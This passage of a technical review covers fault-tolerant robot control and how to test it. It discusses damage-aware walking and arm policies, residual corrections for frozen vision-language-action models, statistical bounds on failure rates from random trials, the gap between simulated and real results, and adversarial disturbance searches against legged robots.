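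A policy trained on the same damage, with the same network size and training budget but without the health estimates, did worse on all eleven simulated tasks. The table gives results for four of them, as average total reward for the walking tasks and success rates for the arm tasks.

| Task | Healthy training only | Damage, no health estimate | Damage and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 quadruped, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
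| Cassie biped, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm opening a drawer or cabinet | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Exposure to damage alone brought modest gains on ten tasks and a small loss on the eleventh, cube stacking. Knowing which joints are weak may explain only part of the advantage of the policy with health estimates, because that policy also benefits from ten steps of history, whereas the policy without them sees only the current reading. Gravina and colleagues found that even one earlier reading helps a great deal. Testing a policy with the same ten steps and no health labels would separate the effect of memory from that of the estimates.

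The definition of a dead motor also differs between the robots in this study. On Go2 and Cassie, the command is a target angle measured from a default pose. Multiplying it by zero leaves the joint pulling towards its default angle at full strength, so the leg can still bear weight, unlike a leg with an unpowered joint. The large gains for these two robots therefore apply to joints that move too little, and are weaker evidence about joints that have lost their torque. The researchers leave locked joints, delays, combined sensor and motor faults, and real hardware to future work.

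*FT-WBC* simulates faults in a Go2 robot with an arm on its back by scaling the torque itself. In most training episodes, the simulator cut all three motors of one leg to at most a quarter of their strength. One network uses the last five sets of leg readings to estimate the probability that each of the twelve leg joints is faulty. In one simulated sequence of faults, it identified the right joint within about 0.05 seconds. A second network uses these probabilities to adjust how far the body tilts when the arm reaches for something, so that the robot does not lean onto a faulty leg.

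The researchers then tested single-joint faults, including locked joints. In each trial, the robot walked and then made a series of reaches. The table gives the percentage of trials without a fall, averaged over six joints.

| Controller | Motor at 10% | Motor at 0% | Joint locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault handling | 37.5 | 29.4 | 56.2 |
| No fault estimate for the legs | 67.7 | 52.5 | 76.1 |
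| No tilt correction | 90.2 | 70.3 | 87.0 |
| Complete system | 91.8 | 80.8 | 91.1 |

The complete system survived 91.1% of trials with a locked joint after training on weak motors. This looks like robustness to a new kind of fault. However, even the controller without fault handling survived a locked joint far more often than a dead motor, presumably because a locked leg can still hold the body up. The unfamiliar fault was milder than the worst of the familiar ones, which makes the result less surprising. (The researchers describe the training as exclusively on weakened motors in one place and "primarily" so in another, which matters for a claim about unseen faults.)

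The real robot fell most often with a locked joint. It had to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table 50, 75 or 90 centimetres high, 20 times for each combination of height and fault. It stayed up in 50 of 60 trials with a locked joint, 55 with a dead motor and 59 with a weak one. At 90 centimetres, where the body has to pitch steeply upwards, the robot with a locked joint stayed up in 14 of 20 trials and placed the object in nine. The gap between 50 and 55 could be chance, but these trials do not support the simulated finding that locked joints are the easier fault.

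A robot can also use a diagnosis to switch between whole controllers. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained four specialist controllers for a Go2: one for the healthy robot, one for a failed front leg, one for a failed hind leg, and one for the loss of both hind legs, when the robot has to drag its body. A detector uses a history of sensor data to activate one specialist. In simulation, the specialists earned more reward than a single network trained on all four conditions, and the gap was widest when both hind legs had failed. Specialists with 32 units per layer did about as well as a single network with 128.

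Each specialist learns only from the simulated robots with its own fault, so Turrisi and colleagues ran more than 16,384 robots at once to give each specialist about 4,096. They expect the method to use data less efficiently as the number of faults grows. On hardware, they switched off both hind legs, and the robot pulled itself across flat ground with its forelegs. They then disabled only one hind leg and had the robot cross rocks on the other three. The design relies heavily on the fault detector, because a wrong diagnosis puts a specialist trained for a different fault in control of the robot.

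### Correcting a frozen controller

Retraining a large vision-language-action model for every possible fault is expensive, and its owner may not release it for retraining. A correction leaves the original controller alone and adds to its command:

$$u_t = \pi(o_t) + r_t.$$

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* computes $r_t$ without any faults in training. Engineers first record the joint movements of the healthy simulated robot. In use, the software works out which part of the stride the robot is in, looks up the recorded joint angles for that part, and measures the gap $e_t$ between them and the actual angles. The quantity that drives learning is

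$$\dot e_t + \Lambda e_t,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a set of fixed gains. A simple rule adjusts the correction's weights at every step to reduce this error. The correction gains influence when the robot's average reward stays below its earlier best, and fades when performance is normal. Under moderate faults this raised the total reward by up to 66% for a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and up to 53% for a simulated humanoid, with smaller benefits under severe faults.

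The method needs joint sensors and a running measure of reward. In these benchmarks the reward depends largely on forward speed, which real walking robots often cannot measure directly. Capping the size of the correction prevents extreme commands, but a small wrong command at the wrong moment can still make the robot fall. The correction also steers the robot back towards its healthy gait. Kyon's switch to a three-legged gait after a knee failure suggests that this is sometimes the wrong target.

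J-PARC, which Jo and colleagues built to correct the commands of models that control robot arms, learns from faults. For training, they ran the arm twice from the same starting state, once healthy and once with a joint locked. If the faulty arm's gripper stayed within 2 centimetres of the next point on the healthy path, the target correction was zero. Otherwise, the target was a change that would steer the gripper back towards the path. A network learned to predict these targets from the current state, the planned commands and the last six steps. It also received the output of an encoder trained on labelled examples to recognise which joint was faulty. J-PARC changes only the direction and distance of the gripper's movement and leaves its rotation and grip to the original model.

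The correction needs joint positions and speeds and a record of recent commands during use, but no fault signal. Training it is more demanding because someone has to produce both healthy and faulty runs of the relevant tasks. Jo and colleagues trained a separate correction for each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. They left joints 1 and 3 out of the training because locking either made most tasks nearly impossible.

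The next table gives the percentage of successful runs for the unmodified π0.5, π0.5 with J-PARC, and the noise-trained π0.5. Jo and colleagues made the noise-trained version using the method of Guo and colleagues.

| Locked joint | π0.5 | Noise-trained π0.5 | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 72.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 36.0 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
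| 4 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |

The healthy arm succeeds in 96.6% of runs, so J-PARC's increase from 48.4 to 55.2% recovers about a seventh of the success lost to the locks. For the five joints it trained on, average success rose from 66.7 to 76.2%, recovering about a third of the loss. The healthy arm still succeeded in 97.0% of runs with the correction. J-PARC also helped with a fault it had not trained on. When friction was 150 times normal, average success rose from 61.4 to 66.6%.

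The diagnosis contributed little of this improvement. Without the encoder or the history, the correction brought the five-joint average to 71.1%. Adding the encoder raised it to 72.3%, and adding the history raised it to 76.2%. On the real WidowX arm, the unmodified model failed every attempt with joint 4 or 5 locked, while J-PARC succeeded in most trials of the one task tested.

### Why training on noisy commands did not help with locked joints

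The noise-trained model did no better than the original with any of the seven joints locked. Yet the training method had worked on the problem it was designed for. Guo and colleagues took recorded expert commands $A$ and searched for the small error $\delta$ that the model fitted worst. They then trained on the clean and the altered commands together:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, L(\theta; A) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le 0.03} L(\theta; A + \delta) \Big].$$

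Here $L$ measures how badly the model fits the commands, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and 0.03 is 1.5% of a command's full range. A similar procedure covered disturbed images and instructions. With five kinds of command noise, the average success rate of π0 rose from 44.5% to 53.3%.

A locked joint causes a different kind of error. For a small movement, the gripper's displacement is roughly the sum of each joint's contribution,

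$$\Delta x \approx \sum_i J_i(q)\,\Delta q_i,$$

where $\Delta q_i$ is the turn of joint $i$ and $J_i(q)$ is how the gripper moves when that joint turns. Locking joint $j$ removes the term $J_j(q)\,\Delta q_j$. The missing movement grows with the movement that the task requires, so it can be far larger than 1.5% of a command, and its direction depends on the arm's pose.

A locked joint also requires a different response than slight random noise does. With slight noise, the original command is still about right, and the next camera image shows any remaining error. When a joint locks, the model has to move the gripper another way, using joints that would normally do something else. Guo and colleagues train the model to give steady commands in recorded situations, all from an arm without faults. Their training never includes the poses that an arm with a locked joint drifts into, and it never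 rewards the model for a different movement.

The method's biggest gain on command noise was against a constant bias, where success rose from 23.0% to 42.3%. A bias lasts for the whole run, as a lock does, so a fault's persistence alone is probably not the obstacle. With a bias, however, the arm can still move in every direction.

Guo and colleagues developed the method on π0 and OpenVLA, but Jo and colleagues applied it to π0.5, and the retraining may not have made that model more tolerant of noise. If it did not, the model's failure with locked joints is weak evidence about whether such tolerance transfers. Testing the retrained model on noisy commands would show whether it tolerates noise better.

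### Whether adaptation removes the boundary

Randomisation may only move the point at which a policy fails. On this view, a policy trained on thrust losses of up to 50% copes with about that much, and training on losses of up to 70% would only raise that limit, probably with some loss of speed. The drone results fit this view, but the quadruped that Banuş and colleagues pushed often survived pushes larger than any in its training, so the limit need not match the training range.

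Advocates of online adaptation reply that a controller able to estimate its own condition can handle faults beyond that range. The rise from 31% to over 70% at a 60% loss is good evidence for this, because both policies had the same policy network, reward and amount of training. But the adaptive policy still failed on up to three courses in ten, so it has a limit too. Its encoder learned from losses of 50% or less, so the six numbers it outputs for a worse fault may not be useful to the policy. By the hovering arithmetic, there is also little margin before the drone has to spin, which its training never required.

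Adaptation also introduces new failures. The controller can recognise a fault only after some motion has followed it, and a drone or a walking robot may not have that time. The controller also relies on its sensors to diagnose motor faults. If a joint sensor sticks at one value, its readings resemble those of a locked joint, and the controller may start to compensate for damage that does not exist. A policy that ignores past readings would not make this mistake.

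Neither approach proves that a robot is safe, even inside the training range. A success rate of 96% at a 45% loss means that four flights in a hundred fail with a fault that the policy had trained for. The failures at 60% do not show that recovery was impossible. If one combination of weak rotor, speed and turn always ends in a crash but rarely comes up, it hardly affects the average reward, so training does little to correct it. Searching for disturbances that make the policy fail, then fine-tuning on them, targets such cases directly, but only the ones that the search finds.

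## Random trials: choosing the conditions and counting the runs

Even policies trained on faults fail some of the time, so a safety claim needs a figure for how often. To get one, a tester can run the controller many times under randomly drawn disturbances and faults, count the failures, and compute an upper bound that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define failure precisely enough for software to count it.
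2. List the types of fault and set a range of severity for each.
3. Decide when each fault begins and how long it lasts.
4. Run the controller repeatedly, drawing a new starting state and new faults each time.
5. Compute the upper bound from the number of runs and the number of failures.

The chosen faults, severities and timings make up the test envelope, and the bound applies only inside it.

### Defining failure and the faults to test

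*SmallSatSim* (Schwartz, Hansson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for small free-flying spacecraft, defines success explicitly. A run succeeds if the spacecraft ends within 25 centimetres and about 14 degrees of its target, drifts and turns slower than set limits, and stays that way for five consecutive steps. These criteria measure whether the spacecraft completed its task. A safety test would instead check at every step whether the spacecraft has entered a failure set, since it can bump into a space station and still finish in the right place.

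Researchers ran 100 trials of a conventional, model-based controller for each of several thruster faults. It succeeded in every trial with a dead thruster, a weak one or a faulty valve, but in only 45 with a thruster stuck fully on. Simulating thruster failure only by switching thrusters off would have missed this danger.

### Grounding severity in the hardware

Benchmarks often choose severities for convenience, as Chen and colleagues did with their three levels. *SEAR* (2026) notes that the severities in LIBERO-RIG are not meant to represent measured drift in real robots, and that the same level can be physically milder for one fault than for another. An operator who knows that a controller passed level two therefore still knows little about how it would perform on a particular worn-out arm.

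A better starting point is to command the real motors and record what they do. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) reports that, in such a test, the robot's propellers could lift 1.16 times its weight, while the simulated ones could lift only about half its weight. The real servo turned at up to 10 radians per second, compared with 2 in simulation. Halving the thrust in that simulator would have tested the robot with less than a quarter of its real lift.

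Different faults also need a common scale. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, replayed the same commands on a simulated arm with and without each actuator fault and measured how far the gripper strayed from its usual path. They set three severity levels at average deviations of about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres. A delay of 130 milliseconds, a misalignment of 7 degrees or random command noise of 19% was each enough on its own to reach the strongest level. This scale allows a delay to be compared with a misalignment, but an engineer can tell which level applies to a real arm only by measuring its tracking error.

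The simulated fault must also enter the control loop where the real one would. In *LIBERO-RIG*, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97% of runs on one group of tasks when the arm position reported to the network was completely corrupted. Success fell from 96% to 47% when the experimenters added 2-centimetre errors to the position estimate of the low-level controller, which drives the joints. A faulty joint sensor on a real arm can affect both the network and the low-level controller, so corrupting only the network's input may make the fault look harmless.

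### Onset, duration and combinations

The same change can be easier or harder for a robot if it happens during a task instead of before the start, so trials with one timing can't safely replace trials with the other. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the model LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of runs when an object's target location was moved before the start, but in 29% when it was moved during the run. The pattern was reversed for camera changes, with 6% success when they were present from the start and 61% when they came later.

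Some faults matter mainly in one phase. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), sensor noise harmed performance mostly before the gripper touched the object, while a push on the arm lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on average, with no clear effect of timing. Testers should therefore draw the fault's start time at random over the whole run and record it, so they can sort the failures by phase afterwards. For a walking robot, the start times should cover the whole stride, because a knee may fail while the leg is in the air or while it carries the body. Testers should also draw the fault's duration from a range, since Jo and colleagues found that arms recovered less often after a longer lock.

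*Quadrotor Three-Motor Emergency Landing*, a forum post about the PX4 flight software, describes a test in which a script switches off one simulated motor only after the drone has hovered near its target height for two seconds, rather than at a random time. Four motors, three heights and two reaction delays make 24 cases. The cases are easy to repeat, but they leave out a motor failure in a fast turn. They also don't give a failure probability, because the author chose them instead of drawing them at random.

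Faults also interact, so a controller can handle each one separately and still fail when they occur together. Sawada and Kasahara applied six kinds of change to 400 set-ups of simulated arm tasks, first separately and then all together. At the mild setting, three quarters of the model VLA-JEPA's failures in the combined test came from set-ups in which it had passed all six separate tests. The model still passed all six separate tests in 88% of set-ups and the combined test in 87%, because in other set-ups it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one.

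VLA-JEPA's outputs are partly random, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The researchers found similar rates when they repeated the tests, but chance would also produce similar rates each time. OpenVLA-OFT gives firmer evidence because its outputs are not random, and its outcome still changed in 27% of the set-ups at the medium setting.

Some combinations of changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* look far worse. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of runs with a change to the task's conditions and 92.5% with a change to the surroundings, but only 12.5% with both. Four other models scored between 9 and 13% on the same pair. There are eight test tasks, and 12.5% is one eighth, so the combination may have made seven of the tasks impossible. Before blaming the controller, a tester should check that another controller, or a person operating the robot, can still do the task.

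### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose that a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of $N$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. The tester wants a controller this bad to pass with a probability of at most $\delta$, so

$$(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The inequality reverses in the last step because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. The confidence, $1-\delta$, describes the test, which passes a controller whose failure rate is $p$ or more with probability at most $\delta$. This confidence is not the probability that this particular controller is safe.

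| Failure rate to exclude | Confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 5% in each of nine conditions | 90% for all nine together | 88 per condition, 792 in total |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 95% | About three million |

For small $p$, $N$ is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/p$, the form used in *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026). At 95% confidence, this is about three divided by the failure rate. The number of runs matters even when every run succeeds. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) illustrates this by comparing ten safe landings out of ten with 200 out of 200. By the rule above, at 90% confidence, ten safe landings exclude only failure rates above 21%, while 200 exclude those above 1.2%.

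The figure of 88 comes from the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of nine bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, so the correction divides $\delta$ by nine, and each bound must hold with 98.9% confidence. Because $N$ depends on the logarithm of $\delta$, adding conditions raises the number of runs per condition only slightly. The 22 perturbations used by Chen and colleagues form 231 pairs, and excluding a 5% failure rate for all of them at once would take 151 clean runs per pair, or about 35,000 in total. They ran 13,400 per model and did not test any pairs.

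A tester can instead draw a fault at random for each run and compute one bound on the failure rate for the whole mixture. This takes fewer runs but can hide a severe fault. A fault that makes up 1% of the draws and always causes the robot to fail adds only one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

Three million runs of ten seconds each would take a single robot almost a year. A simulator running 4,096 copies at real-time speed would finish in about two hours. Simulation therefore makes it practical to do enough runs for a one-in-a-million claim, but it is harder to show that the simulator is accurate for events that rare.

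### Runs with failures

If the controller fails $k$ times in $N$ runs, the tester looks for the failure rate at which so few failures would be just barely plausible. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer failures. Statistical software can compute the solution as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$. With no failures, the equation becomes the rule for clean runs. The bound is valid for any number of runs, whereas the common bell-curve approximation can be badly wrong when failures are rare.

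*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) lists how many runs it takes to exclude a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. With no failures, it takes 45 runs. One failure raises the requirement to 77, two to 105, ten to 306 and a hundred to 2,275. With a hundred failures, the observed rate is 4.4%, which is close enough to 5% that telling them apart takes many runs.

They also suggest saving effort by adding runs only while early results look promising. The guarantee no longer holds if the tester does this and keeps using the same formula. Suppose a controller fails in exactly 5% of runs, and the tester passes it if it has no failures in 45 runs, at most one in 77, or at most two in 105. If the tester keeps adding runs until the controller meets one of these conditions or reaches 105 runs, its chance of passing is about 18% instead of 10%. The tester should either fix the number of runs in advance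 or use a test designed for early stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an early-stopping test that compares two policies in 10 to 50 trials.

All of these formulas assume independent runs. The PX4 test at first ran several cases in the same simulated world, and a drone left tilted on the ground by one crash affected the next case. Restarting the simulator for each case fixed this. Real trials can share an operator, a battery or a badly placed camera, so 50 runs on one afternoon may give less information than 50 independent runs. *Physical AI* also points out that an episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial.

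### CORE-RL: a controller that passes until its sensors become noisy

GS and colleagues applied these methods to simulated robots, with 10,000 runs per condition, and treated each controller as a vendor's black box. In the SafetyPointGoal task, a simple robot has to reach a goal while keeping the safety cost it incurs in hazardous areas at or below 100 per run. They added random noise to the commands, the readings or both, scaled to each quantity's full range. Three noise levels for commands and three for readings made nine conditions. A controller passed a condition if its Bonferroni-corrected bound was at most 5%.

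The table gives results for a controller trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a method that penalises safety costs. The noise is Gaussian, and the failure figures are percentages of runs.

| Noise on commands / readings | Missed the goal | Broke the safety limit | Either | Upper bound on either | Average reward | Lower bound on average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 21.72 | −278 |
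| 10% / none | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 21.60 | −278 |
| None / 5% | 31.0 | 11.2 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 2.25 | −298 |
| None / 10% | 62.0 | 15.2 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 0.97 | −299 |
| 10% / 10% | 63.1 | 15.1 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 0.95 | −299 |

The controller passes under nominal conditions but fails in 68% of runs with 10% noise on both commands and readings. Noise on the readings causes nearly all of the failures, so a tester who added noise only to the commands would have concluded that noise barely affects this controller.

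A run counts as a failure if the robot misses the goal or breaks the safety limit. Both criteria matter, because either one alone can mislead. Another controller, trained with the common PPO algorithm without a safety penalty, reached the goal in every nominal run but broke the limit in 10.6% of them. In a similar task with a simulated car, 10% noise on the sensor readings reduced the PPO controller's safety violations from 19.5% to 13.8% of runs. But the car now missed the goal in 81% of runs, and violations may have fallen only because it met fewer hazards.

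The combined figure overstates the danger, though. Of the 68 percentage points in the table's last row, 53 come from runs in which the robot missed the goal without breaking the safety limit. Missing the goal may be harmless for a ground robot but may destroy a drone that has to land. GS and colleagues publish all three rates, so readers can choose the one that fits their robot.

Whether a controller passes also depends on the safety limit. The training target was an average cost of 25, while the test allowed up to 100 in each run. Under one mild perturbation type, the upper bound averaged 3.3% over the nine conditions with a limit of 100 and 19.9% with a limit of 50, so a client who required the lower limit would have rejected the same controller.

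In the car task, the safety-penalised controller failed in 4.6% of nominal runs, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, above the 5% threshold. Without the Bonferroni correction, the bound would have been about 4.9%. A pass or fail this close to the threshold deserves little weight.

GS and colleagues describe the mild perturbation as adversarial, but shifts of up to 6% in the readings left the failure rate in SafetyPointGoal at about 3%, while uniform random noise at the 5% setting raised it to 25%. A perturbation chosen to cause failure should do at least as much harm as smaller random noise, so passing this test is poor evidence about the worst case. Learned adversaries search for the worst case more systematically.

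### Why the reward bounds say almost nothing

The last column of the table comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds an average when every individual value lies between $a$ and $b$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true average reward $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu \ge \hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the observed average. With 10,000 runs and the corrected $\delta$, the square root is 0.015. The published bounds lie 300 below the observed averages, so the assumed range $b-a$ must be 20,000. The observed averages in the table all lie between 0 and 22.

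As a result, the bound falls only from −278 to −299 while the failure rate rises from 3% to 68%. Bringing the bound within one point of the observed average would take about 900 million runs at this range. A narrower range, if the tester could justify one, would help far more than adding runs. Failure counts do not have this problem because each run scores 0 or 1. The bound limits only the average reward, and single runs can score much lower, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward the controller would receive.

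### What the failure bound leaves out

A bound on failures covers only the conditions the tester sampled, so the controller in the table has no certificate for a frozen sensor reading, a dead motor or 15% noise. The bound also applies only to runs in which the fault occurs. To estimate failures in service, an operator has to multiply the bound by how often the fault happens, which the trials do not measure. If a weak knee causes a fall in at most 5% of the runs where it occurs, and a knee weakens in one run out of 1,000, this fault causes a fall in at most one run out of 20,000.

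Persistent faults are easy to leave out of random trials. Suppose that the gravity reading of a walking robot has a random error with a spread of 5 degrees, redrawn 50 times a second. Averaged over one second, the error has a spread of only $5/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.7 degrees, and the body's inertia does some of that averaging. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias of 5 degrees. Passing a test with noise that changes at every step is therefore weak evidence that a controller can handle a miscalibrated sensor.

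Experimental results match this arithmetic. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) tested an object-pushing policy 1,000 times per noise setting. Errors that stayed constant through a run hurt performance more than errors redrawn at each step, and a little redrawn noise seemed to help. *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023) found that adding random noise to a biased distance reading raised one drone policy's success rate from 35% to over 70%. Testers therefore cannot assume that adding a second error to a sensor always makes the result worse.

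The remedy is to sample persistent faults directly, drawing one value per run and holding it. Jo and colleagues did this by locking a joint for a whole episode. GS and colleagues did something similar in the car task by fixing a delay or a change in mass and friction. Their safety-penalised controller tolerated some variation in the physics but was unreliable when its commands arrived late.

### How well simulated results predict hardware results

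Nearly all of these trials are run in simulation, and the confidence level doesn't account for errors in the simulator. With enough runs, a tester can be 99.9% confident of the simulated robot's failure rate, but the real robot's rate may differ.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real success rates for one robot-arm policy in 35 combinations of task and condition. The correlation was moderate ($R^2$ = 0.49). On the fitted line, a real success rate of 50% corresponds to 58% in simulation. The simulator was better at predicting how much of its normal success the policy would keep under a given change, with an average error of 12 percentage points. Each real figure comes from only 20 trials, so chance explains some of the scatter. Most of the changes were visual, such as a different table colour, and none involved a broken joint.

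Simulators can also underestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower, though the simulation largely preserved the comparison between policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real performance over three tasks, with points close to the line where the two are equal. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), the simulated and real rankings of five models had a Kendall's tau of 0.60, so the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly if there were no ties.

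This is good enough to choose between policies that differ a lot, but not to support a claim about rare failures. An error of 7 points is 70 times as large as a failure rate of 0.1%. No standard allowance corrects for it, because some simulators are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Faults probably increase the error, because they push the robot into hard impacts and motor limits, where engineers have the least data for checking the model.

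### How few hardware runs are usual

*PhAIL* (2026) surveys 13 papers that tested vision-language-action models on real robots. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) puts the usual number of trials for comparing policies at 20 to 30, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts it at 10 to 60. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the 95% confidence interval from ten trials extends about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 trials for comparisons on single tasks. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

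A team at the Toyota Research Institute runs more trials than most, with 50 on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the team's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

A safety claim requires more runs than a comparison. Twenty hardware runs without a failure show, with 90% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 11%. At the same confidence level, the six successful flights of a real drone with a damaged propeller, described in the previous section, show only that the rate is no higher than 32%, even if the three levels of damage count as one condition. Jo and colleagues have no hardware runs for most of the joint locks they simulated.

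## Searching for the disturbances that cause failure

Random trials seldom find a failure that requires a particular series of pushes at particular moments. A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next disturbance, so it can find such a series in far fewer runs. A failure found this way disproves a claim that the controller is safe throughout the test envelope, but it does not show how often the controller fails.

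### The search as an optimisation problem

The tester first sets limits on how hard a push may be, how wrong a reading may be and how fast either may change. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that takes the robot closest to the failure set, or furthest into it. Using the margin $g$, which is negative inside the failure set, the problem is

$$\min_{d_0,\dots,d_{T-1}} \; \min_{t \le T} \; g(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d_t| \le d_{\max}, \quad |d_t - d_{t-1}| \le r.$$

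Here $d_t$ stands for everything the tester can alter at step $t$, including pushes, sensor errors and the operator's commands. A result below zero is a failure. The search is large because a tester who alters six quantities 50 times a second must choose 300 numbers for each second of walking.

Black-box optimisation treats those numbers as one point, runs the simulation, and moves towards points that gave a lower margin. This suits disturbances that stay fixed for a whole run, such as the position of a lamp. For sequences of disturbances, testers more often use reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, which observes the robot and picks the next disturbance at every step. It can time a push for when a leg is in the air.

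Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists three possible goals, which are to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) looked for the most likely failure of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The adversary's reward depends on both whether the system fails and how likely the disturbances are, so it looks for the disturbance sequence with the highest probability $\prod_t p(d_t)$ among those that cause failure.

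### A learned adversary against a simple walking policy

Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2024) applied this kind of search to ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They began with a small policy that walks without sensing the terrain. In simulation, the robot walked forwards on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while they pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

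The robot first went through four standard tests: a constant push in a random direction, a new random push every two seconds, a full-strength push in a new random direction every two seconds, and a single push lasting a fifth of a second. It didn't fall once in 1,000 trials. An adversary then trained with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

At each step the adversary's reward was

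$$-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\Big).$$

The first term subtracts one point for every step on which the robot has not failed. The others reward tilting the body ($g_z$ rises from −1 when the robot stands to 1 when it is upside down), rocking it, and driving joint torques past their limits. The adversary is therefore rewarded for getting closer to a fall even before it has caused one. A penalty on the adversary's weights keeps its output smooth. Without this penalty, the output jumped between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

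The search's success depended on the adversary's reward. A common choice is the negative of the walking policy's reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the adversary made the robot walk badly but never knocked it over. A fall ends the run and so stops the penalties for bad walking, so the adversary received more reward from a long, clumsy walk than from a fall.

### Why both results are true

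The standard tests measure how often the robot falls when pushed in those four patterns. If it never falls in a thousand trials, a failure rate above 0.3% under those patterns can be excluded at 95% confidence. The adversary searches for any sequence of pushes within the limit that makes the robot fall, and such a sequence can exist even if the robot almost never falls in the standard tests.

The standard tests and the adversary use the same force limit, but the standard tests hold each push steady or change it every two seconds, while the adversary can change it at every control step. Running more of the standard tests therefore could not have produced the adversary's sequences. The test envelope has to specify how fast a push may change as well as how strong it may be.

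Drawing random pushes more often has limited benefit. A slower adversary, which could change its push only five times a second, took an average of 1.38 seconds, or about seven pushes, to make the robot fall. If each of the seven pushes had to lie in the right quarter of all directions, a random sequence would meet that condition about once in $4^7$ attempts, or about once in 16,000.

Shi and colleagues built the slower adversary to compare it with people. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics and gave each five minutes with a pair of joysticks to push the robot and alter its sideways and turning commands. Three of them made it fall, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. More practice might have helped the others, but an engineer who shoves a robot for a few minutes without making it fall learns little about its worst case.

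### The controller from the Subterranean Challenge

The harder target was a controller that had helped a team win the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This controller senses the terrain, has a memory of earlier readings, and seldom failed in the field. The adversary could alter three channels:

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
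| Velocity commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
| Error in the orientation reading | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each quantity could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 20 milliseconds. The 3-degree figure has a basis in measurement, since the error in the robot's own orientation estimate peaked at almost 3 degrees when the researchers compared it with motion-capture cameras on a flat indoor floor.

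Forces are hard to reproduce on hardware, so the researchers altered only the orientation readings and the commands in the physical test. The robot lost its balance on flat ground both in simulation and in reality, where an emergency stop ended the trial before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation error down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both. This doesn't establish 2 degrees as a safe limit, because they scaled down an attack developed for 3 degrees, and an adversary trained for 2 degrees might find a different attack that succeeds.

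Adversaries that could alter only commands, only sensor readings or only forces did not make the controller fail, but those that could alter any two of the three did. Tests that injected one fault at a time would therefore have missed these failures.

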